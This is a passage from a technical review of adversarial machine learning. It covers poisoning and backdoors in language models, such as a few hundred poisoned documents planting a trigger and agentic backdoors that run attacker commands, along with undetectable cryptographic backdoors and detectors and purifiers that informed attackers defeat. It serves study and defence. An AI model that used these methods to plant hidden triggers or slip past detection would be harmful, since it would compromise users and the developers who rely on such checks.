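Biggio and Roli describe two incidents that they consider evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Microsoft shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to imitate human conversation, after 16 hours because it had started posting racist and offensive remarks. The antivirus company Kaspersky Lab was accused of submitting harmless files as malware to VirusTotal, a shared database, so that competing products would raise false alarms, which Kaspersky denied. The Tay incident shows that outsiders can corrupt a system that learns from them, but it does not show that anyone has planted a hidden error in one, because Tay's bad behaviour was public within hours.

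### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. If that percentage is fixed, poisoning should get harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the amount usually considered best for a given computing budget. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount.

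Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor, meant to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random places in the training data, and used three random seeds for each combination.

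The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A backdoor may need few poisoned examples because clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase. Clean text can dilute the poison, but it can't teach the model to respond differently to that phrase. Test sets miss the backdoor because they also lack the trigger. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training updates on poisoned text, and point out that larger models learn more from each example.

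The result also held for other behaviours. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples determined how well a trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused when the phrase was only similar to the trigger, so testing it with similar phrases would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

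Souly and colleagues' results don't establish that 250 documents can compromise any model. The largest model they tested was small by current standards, and more complex behaviour may take more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

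*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, October 2026) tested whether a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data. The study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, the agent ran a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model did so about 92% of the time, and larger models were more vulnerable. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%. A harmful backdoor can therefore survive clean training, but the 92% result took about 600 times the share of poisoned text that was needed to make Souly's largest model produce gibberish.

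Attackers can also interfere after pretraining. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint gets the backdoor without handling the data that produced it.

### Does effective poison have to look unusual?

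Biggio and Roli argue that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the training data to have any effect, so they regard such examples as outliers. Developers can remove outliers before training, or use robust statistics, which limit the influence of any one example.

Poisoned examples must differ from clean data in some way to do harm, because random draws from the same distribution of inputs and labels would only make the training set larger. But an outlier test may not measure the difference that affects training.

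If the malware detector's developers discard any file more than two standard deviations from the average of its class, they will remove the single file with a score of 40, which is 2.9 standard deviations from the poisoned average. But they will keep the six files with a score of 10, because those files raise both the average and the standard deviation, which leaves them only 1.1 standard deviations away.

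The developers could use the median instead of the average for the legitimate class. The file with a score of 40 then moves the threshold only from 5 to 5.25, and a score of a million would move it no further. The six moderate files still move it to 6.5. Robust statistics work well against a few extreme examples, but less well against many plausible ones.

An outlier test would suit the SVM attack with a linear kernel, where the damage kept growing as the poisoned example moved away from the data and Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far it could go. With an RBF kernel, an example's influence fades with distance, so the attacker gains nothing by moving it very far. In the digit experiments, the poisoned examples also became less obviously mislabelled as the attack went on. The lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened until it looked more like a 1, and a 9 labelled as an 8 grew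 a rounder lower half.

A backdoor trigger can be even harder to detect with a general test. The single bright pixel in BadNets changes an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1. Moving a pen stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 long sideways by two pixels completely changes 80 pixels, for a distance of about 8.9, and people's handwriting varies by at least that much. The trigger would therefore barely affect the result of a test that compared whole images. Developers could find every poisoned image by checking for bright pixels in the bottom right corner, but only if they knew to look there.

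A person who checks the labels will not catch clean-label poison, and its pixels are close to those of a normal image. In feature space, however, a poisoned image labelled "dog" lies close to images of fish. A developer who compared each label with those of the nearest examples in feature space might catch it. A weaker form of Biggio and Roli's claim therefore holds, because the poison does differ from unpoisoned data, but only in a comparison that the developer must think to make. The same test would also remove unpoisoned examples that happen to be unusual, which a model may need to handle rare cases.

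Poisoned text can also be hard to detect. Souly's poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, so a filter for improbable text would probably have caught them. But Souly and colleagues cite a subtler attack by Bouaziz and others, which optimises the training text so that a model learns the response to a secret prompt that never appears in it, so a developer could not find the attack by searching the data for the prompt.

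Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through. Biggio and Roli mention ensembles, in which several models vote. If developers split the data into 1,000 parts and train a separate model on each, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 models. A decision that would have been 800 votes to 200 would still win by 550 to 450 at worst, but one of 700 to 300 could be overturned. Developers don't need to recognise the poison, but each model sees only a thousandth of the data, which would severely weaken a language model.

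### Looking for the backdoor in the finished model

Inspecting the training data may not reveal the attack, so developers can also inspect the model. In the BadNets traffic-sign detector, certain neurons were active only when the trigger was present. A method called trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the input pattern that most reliably produces one suspicious output.

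An attacker who controls the whole training process can defeat any such inspection, at least for some kinds of model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this using cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company can then sell loan applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

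One way to build a backdoor is to add a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the two models can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ. For scale, a random input would pass a check for 128 particular bits about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. This is an extreme form of the blind-spot problem. Backdoored inputs must be vanishingly rare in the natural distribution, because otherwise they would lower the model's accuracy and reveal the backdoor.

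Another method produces a tampered model that withstands inspection of its full parameters and training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. Distinguishing this model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The proof covers certain simple models built on random features, including networks with one hidden layer, but not deep networks trained in the usual way.

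This only partly answers Biggio and Roli, whose argument concerns poisoned data. In the construction with tampered random numbers, the training data are clean, so an outlier test would find nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that an attacker could achieve the same secrecy by poisoning data, because existing statistical tests can find the traces poisoning leaves in a model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on attackers who plant a secret rule for recognising triggers using only the labels of poisoned examples. The model learns the rule from those examples during training, so a defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

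Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results, and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows how well attacker and defender could tell new triggers from other sequences after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing gives 50%:

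| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models recognised more than 80% of the examples they had trained on, but they had only memorised them.

This result is encouraging for defenders, but it assumes they already have thousands of labelled triggers, and finding the first is usually the hard part. Kaneko also tried generating the examples by trigger inversion, using rules that required several secret strings to appear together. This worked as well as knowing the true labels for one or two strings, but with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The proof also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as in the clean-label attack on the fish.

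A developer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one method, adding random noise to every input to try to destroy the trigger. The developer has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger one. Extra training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoor can survive it, and Gu's traffic-sign backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs.

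### Checking where data and models come from

Provenance checks don't depend on what the poison looks like. Carlini and colleagues proposed that anyone who publishes a list of images also publish a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does. Users can then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets they studied now include these hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them.

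Rejecting images that don't match their original hash stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hash. Websites often resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hash. A looser hash that ignored such changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design poisoned images to match it.

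For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Since volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, this would keep malicious edits out of the snapshot for roughly 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot's release by a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Both measures work less well for articles that few people watch.

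A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If the attacker published the poison before the dataset's creators collected it, the hash will match. General web crawls have no trusted original to compare with, and Souly's 250 documents could come from ordinary web pages that contained the poison from the start. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and caption only if they appear together on many sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites instead of one.

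Developers who use someone else's model would need a similar guarantee about how it was trained. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods by which a trainer could prove that they ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since the attacker they describe needs to change only those. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm.

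## Can a model detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs?

If a model's answers are unreliable away from its training data, the direct remedy is to let it refuse to answer there. In the approach Biggio and Roli describe, the designer draws a tight boundary around each class, and the model rejects any input outside all the boundaries. A tighter boundary leaves an attacker less empty space to use, but it also makes the model reject more legitimate inputs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the model rejects 5% of legitimate inputs, it rejects about 500 legitimate inputs for every attack it could catch.

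### Rejection on the iCub robot

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) tried this on the iCub robot. A network trained on ImageNet turned each camera image into 4,096 features. Each of the 28 objects had its own support vector machine, which scored how well the features matched that object. Normally the system picks the object with the highest score, even if all 28 scores are negative. They changed the rule so that the system rejected an image unless at least one score was above zero. They used RBF units, whose response weakens as an input gets farther from the training examples, so an image with unfamiliar features would get no positive score. After rejecting an image, the robot could ask a person to name the object.

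Melis and colleagues plotted accuracy against the Euclidean length of the change an attacker could make. In most of the tests, rejection slowed the fall in accuracy as the allowed change grew. Accuracy rose when the allowed change was smallest, presumably because rejecting an altered image counts as a success, while rejecting a clean one counts as an error. The researchers think that slight changes moved images into empty parts of the feature space, where the rule rejected them. Larger changes moved the features into the target class, and the rule accepted them.

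In a test with seven objects, the researchers also tightened the thresholds so that each classifier missed another 5% of its own object's images. The system became significantly harder to fool but misclassified more clean images.

### When the features match

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a detergent bottle until its features are identical to those of a real cup. A detector that uses only these features must accept both pictures or reject both, because it receives the same input for each. The match doesn't have to be exact. If the altered picture's features are as close to those of real cups as the cups' features are to one another, a threshold strict enough to reject the picture will also reject many cups.

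Melis and colleagues measured how far the features move when an image changes. Changing images by a pixel distance of 10 in a random direction moved the features by 0.022 on average. Changes of the same length in an adversarial direction moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. The researchers concluded that engineers would have to retrain the layers that compute the features, so that a small change to the image causes only a small change in the features. They cite one earlier attempt at such training, which its developers had tested only on small distortions.

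A detector could also examine the pixels directly, where the altered bottle remains unusual.

### Estimating how likely an image is

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, argued that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution. To estimate p(x), they used PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it:

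p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Small effects accumulate in this product. If an attack makes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image 1% less probable, the density of the whole image falls by a factor of about 26 trillion.

The test compares a new image with the N training images. If T of the training images have a density no higher than the new image's, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images and T = 499, the p-value is about 0.01. A designer who rejected every image with a p-value of 0.01 or lower would reject about 1% of ordinary images.

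Attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels systematically lowered the images' density, and the test caught the larger perturbations especially well. Random noise of the same strength also pushed images out of the training distribution, but the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% of clean ones. The strongest attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Whether the classifier makes an error therefore depends more on the direction in which an image leaves the training distribution than on whether it leaves.

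Song and colleagues also noticed that PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less probable, but not changes that make it more probable. An attacker who knows about the test can look for a misleading image to which PixelCNN assigns a high probability.

Estimating the density is different from classifying with a generative model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training a model to represent real data would make it confident only on real data. They used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify digits, because they could attack the generative model itself instead of a separate classifier on top. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. They left open whether another form of generative training might help. One reason for the failure may be that an input's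 rarity cancels out when a model only has to choose between classes, as in the earlier example of the bizarre file.

### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some were neural networks trained to recognise attacked images. Others measured statistical differences between attacked and normal images, or checked whether a prediction stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed. Carlini and Wagner attacked each detector first without taking it into account, then with full knowledge of it. In some cases they also attacked with knowledge of the method but not the parameters.

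The informed attacker treats "attacked" as one more class to avoid. In one version, this extra class's score is the classifier's highest score multiplied by (1 + d), where d is the detector's output and a positive d means rejection. If the highest score is 10 and d is 0.3, the extra class scores 13 and the input is rejected. If the attacker lowers d to −0.3, the extra class scores only 7 and the input is accepted. An ordinary gradient attack on the combined model can fool both the classifier and the detector.

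None of the ten detectors withstood an informed attacker. The table shows how much further, in Euclidean length, the attacker had to change an image on average:

| What the detector uses | Images | Change needed without it | Change needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
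| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The detector with an extra class caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST that were not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade it, they succeeded every time. An attacker who knew the method but created the attacks using a copy trained on different data succeeded 98% of the time.

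One apparent sign of an attack turned out to be a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that attacked images differ from natural ones in the directions along which natural images vary least. In MNIST, those directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always blank in real digits but had been altered slightly by the attacks. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10, which has no blank border.

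Feinman and colleagues' density detector measured how close an image's internal features were to those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals, even though the attack was not designed to fool the detector. As with the iCub, an image with improbable pixels can still have entirely typical features.

The most effective detector used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. It ran each image through the network about 30 times and rejected the image if the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then optimised each image against several versions of the network with random parts switched off, and 98% got through. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger but were still imperceptible.

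### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying correctly?

A detector can reject an adversarial input without finding its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited for small perturbations. If computing time doesn't matter, a detector that withstands perturbations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations half that size.

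Call a detector robust for a clean input x if it labels x correctly without rejecting it, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within a distance ε of x. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2. Given an altered input x′, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If the detector accepts x′, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and output that label.

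The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original x, which is within ε/2 of x′. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector correctly labels everything it accepts within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. However, it may reject more clean inputs.

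A good detector doesn't automatically provide a usable robust classifier, because the classifier built from it may be far too slow to run. It has to search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that a neural network accepts, which is generally infeasible for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each.

Tramèr argues that the result is still informative, because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but it does much worse on new ones. Nobody knew how to use extra computation at test time to make a classifier more robust, so a detector deserved suspicion if its claimed performance implied a slow classifier with record robustness.

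The results reported for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied a classifier more robust than any known. One detector was claimed to reach 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 2.9, when the best classifier reached 30% against changes half as long. Another was claimed to handle changes of length 8.9 to MNIST digits, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks.

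The theorem covers only small changes to inputs that have a correct label. It doesn't cover random static, which has no original input for the search to recover, so rejecting rubbish inputs could be much easier than resisting small perturbations. It also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

### Attacking an out-of-distribution detector

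Out-of-distribution detectors usually have to deal with inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, such as a photograph of an object the model has never seen. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) divides detection methods into two groups. Some score the outputs or features of an already trained network, for example by flagging inputs that receive low confidence or lie far from every class. Others train the network further to separate familiar from unfamiliar data, which requires a large collection of unfamiliar examples.

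An attacker can target the detector's score directly. For example, a detector that relies on confidence would have accepted the noise that Hein and colleagues altered with PGD, because their networks classified it with almost full confidence.

Detectors that measure distance in feature space are unstable because the features are. If an unknown object's features lie 2 units outside the accepted region of a network as unstable as iCub's, random noise with a pixel length of 10 would move them by about 0.02. An adversarial change of the same length could move them by about 2.4, which might be enough to bring them inside. Tramèr also examined a detector that Lee and colleagues had designed to catch both unfamiliar inputs and attacks. They claimed at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20/255 per value, while the best classifier reached 59% for changes up to half that size.

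The attacker may also want the detector to reject a legitimate input. Under Tramèr's definition, the defender succeeds by rejecting an altered image. But if a small sticker makes a car reject a real stop sign as unfamiliar, the attacker has caused an availability violation without producing a wrong label.

Even without an attacker, a network can process unfamiliar images much as it does familiar ones. Khaitan and Banerjee gave Inception v3 paintings and other stylised pictures of ImageNet objects, and measured how much the network's use of its connections differed between classes. The average difference fell from 0.365 for ordinary photographs to 0.064 for the stylised pictures, which often lay close to known classes. They suggest that scoring a trained network may not be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, though they studied the network's structure and did not build a detector.

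### Moving an input back towards the data

Rejection leaves the user without an answer. Purification instead changes the input so that it looks more like the training data, then classifies the result. Song and colleagues proposed this too, looking for the image x* that solves

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

An exact search takes too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image in order and replaces each colour value with the most probable one within the range set by ε_defend. Some of the attack remains if this range is too small, but every image turns into much the same typical picture if it is too large.

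On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues let PixelDefend change each pixel by up to 16 levels. Against attacks of up to 8 levels, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. A version of PixelDefend combined with a network trained on one-step attacks reached 70% under attack, compared with 32% for the best alternative they tested.

Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together. The gradient vanished in the long computation, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. They took this as evidence that such attacks were hard to find. But a purifier that makes only small changes returns roughly what it receives, so an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the purifier weren't there. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that reduced the 46% to 9%. Adding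 PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

### Purifying with diffusion models

Later purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. These purifiers add random noise to the input, use the diffusion model to remove it, and pass the result to the classifier. Nie and colleagues proved that as noise is added, the distribution of attacked images gets steadily closer to that of clean ones, and *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) suggests that this is why the method works.

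The two distributions can get closer and still be easy to tell apart. If an attack changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Suppose the purifier then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Someone who knew both the clean and the attacked image could almost always tell which one the noise had been added to. With a standard deviation of 0.5, which would hide much of the picture, they would still be right 96% of the time. At tolerable noise levels, the attack is therefore still present in the image, and the result depends on what the diffusion model does with it.

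More noise also removes more of the original picture. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a longer noising process lowered accuracy on clean images, while a shorter one made the gradient easier to compute and the purifier easier to attack. A moderate length gave the highest accuracy under attack.

Much of the protection that purifiers provide seems to come from their randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) studied a deterministic setting and concluded that purifiers evade effective attack directions by being unpredictable, but can't remove adversarial perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes. Purification rarely restored the response to the clean image, and more often suppressed or redirected the perturbation.

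### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because each run is random and can take hundreds of steps. The shortcut of ignoring the purifier when calculating the gradient works badly because a diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean images. *ADBM* (2024) judged earlier tests insufficient and calculated the full gradient, averaging it over many random runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites experiments showing that researchers had overestimated the gains from diffusion models.

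*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a small test that ran PGD through an entire diffusion purifier, starting with 64 correctly classified images. The attack took two days on two A100 processors. After 100 iterations, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or 9 of the 64. The purifier is random and sometimes causes errors on images that the system otherwise classifies correctly, so a few of the 55 errors may not be due to the attack.

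DiffBreak (Kassis et al., 2025) achieved a stronger result with smooth changes spread over wide areas of the image. These changes survive independent noise better than fine patterns do, because the noise largely averages out over a wide area. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), this kind of attack can make standard diffusion purification fail.

Their own method adjusts the image repeatedly, using estimates of the clean image at several noise levels. The high-noise estimate u_c keeps the overall structure but loses detail, while the low-noise estimate u_f keeps detail but may also keep some of the attack. With two levels, the purifier moves the image towards

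u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.40 and 0.50, γ = 0.5 gives 0.45 and γ = 1.5 gives 0.55. The method improved robust accuracy under several adaptive attacks, including DiffBreak. On its own, it worked better when the attack budget limited the change to each pixel than when it limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that testing a purifier with an attack that leaves out part of its repeated adjustment can severely overstate its robustness, and that this applies to their own method too.

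New detectors still report results mainly on standard attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a dark square across CIFAR-10 images and measured how uncertain the classifier became, using the average entropy

−Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, while 99% confidence in one of ten classes gives about 0.1. Attacked images had a higher average than clean ones. Across nine standard attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD, the detector was more than 62% accurate in most cases and at best 96.5%.

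Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to attacked images lying close to a decision boundary. If so, images pushed well past the boundary, as in maximum-confidence attacks, would probably be harder to detect. An attacker could also optimise the image against all positions of the square at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with the random networks in the dropout detector.

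## Can training or mathematical proof remove the weak regions?

Detectors and purifiers try to keep attacked inputs out of the regions a classifier gets wrong, but they don't correct its errors. Training can correct some of them by giving the model labelled examples from those regions. An ordinary training image gives the correct label for only one point, but an attacker can use any point nearby, so the model has to learn the correct label for all of them.

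### Training on the worst nearby input

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as a minimax problem, with one search nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of max J(θ, x + δ, y)

The maximum runs over all permitted changes δ, J is the loss and θ stands for the parameters. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the worst-case loss for an image is close to zero, no permitted change to that image can fool the model. One training step works as follows:

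1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and attack each image, keeping its original label.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on them.
4. Attack the next batch afresh, because the new parameters have different weaknesses.

In the earlier linear example with 784 pixels, the image had a score of 2, which gives a loss of 0.13. The attack lowers the score to −1.92 and raises the loss to 2.06. The loss is about seven times as steep at the lower score, so the attacked image has roughly seven times as much influence on the weights.

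Attacked images also contain values that never appear in clean ones. In the earlier classifier with 1,600 unused inputs, ordinary training could not correct the leftover weights because those inputs were always zero. The attack gives each of these inputs a small value that exploits its weight, and training on the attacked images then shrinks the weight.

Step 3 does not account for how the best attack changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this omission if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

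Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical by using their one-step attack, and they weighted clean and attacked digits equally in training. On MNIST, the method cut a maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have missed many of them. Its error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, although the researchers had enlarged the network too.

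Random noise was no substitute. A network trained on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce inputs that the network gets wrong.

### How training can weaken the attack instead

The 17.9% came from a test with the same one-step attack that the researchers had used in training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch with one-step attacks towards the least likely class. The table shows its accuracy when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels:

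| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step attack | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated attack | 0.7% | 1.5% |

A network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The method uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls this label leaking and recommends one-step attacks that don't use the correct label.

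Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) why training on one-step attacks fails. Training can reduce the loss on these attacks either by making all nearby images safe or by bending the loss sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there no longer points towards the worst errors. In the second case, the attack produces harmless images, but other nearby images still fool the model.

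They found this second outcome in the Inception v3 network. One-step attacks calculated from its own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6%, while attacks calculated on four other networks produced error rates of 35.2% to 36.3%. The one-step attack was therefore more effective without access to the network. The network's average gradient was larger than that of an ordinary Inception v3, so the loss had not become flat. Taking a small random step before calculating the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger.

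Tramèr and colleagues then also trained on attacks made against other, fixed networks, because the network in training can't weaken those. Their best network won the first round of a 2017 defence competition, in which attackers could not see the models. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD still reliably fools such networks when the attacker has their parameters.

### Repeated attacks and larger networks

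Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images, which they generated using PGD from a random starting point. A network can't easily resist this attack by distorting the loss around the original image, because the search starts elsewhere and recalculates the gradient at every step. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of 2 grey levels and limited the total change to any pixel to 8 levels.

PGD training also required larger networks. An ordinary decision boundary only has to separate the training images, but a robust one also has to avoid the box of altered images around each one. Small networks that could learn to classify clean digits gave every digit the same label when trained with PGD. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the network ten times wider.

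Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts at ε = 0.3. This was much better than 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, but MNIST is an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A change of 0.3 can't push a blank pixel past the halfway point, so rounding removes most of the attack.

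Each step of the PGD attack needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, which ran on 53 machines.

### The best results in 2026

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size, one looks for the smallest successful change, and the last is Square Attack, the random search described earlier. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks networks by this measure.

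*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in each category as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Same network, clean images | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
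| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

An attacker can make the best CIFAR-10 network misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right, using changes that people would mostly overlook.

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted. Any progress since then appears to have been small. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used four of the strongest ImageNet networks, and the best reached 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

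### Data, computing power and a possible ceiling

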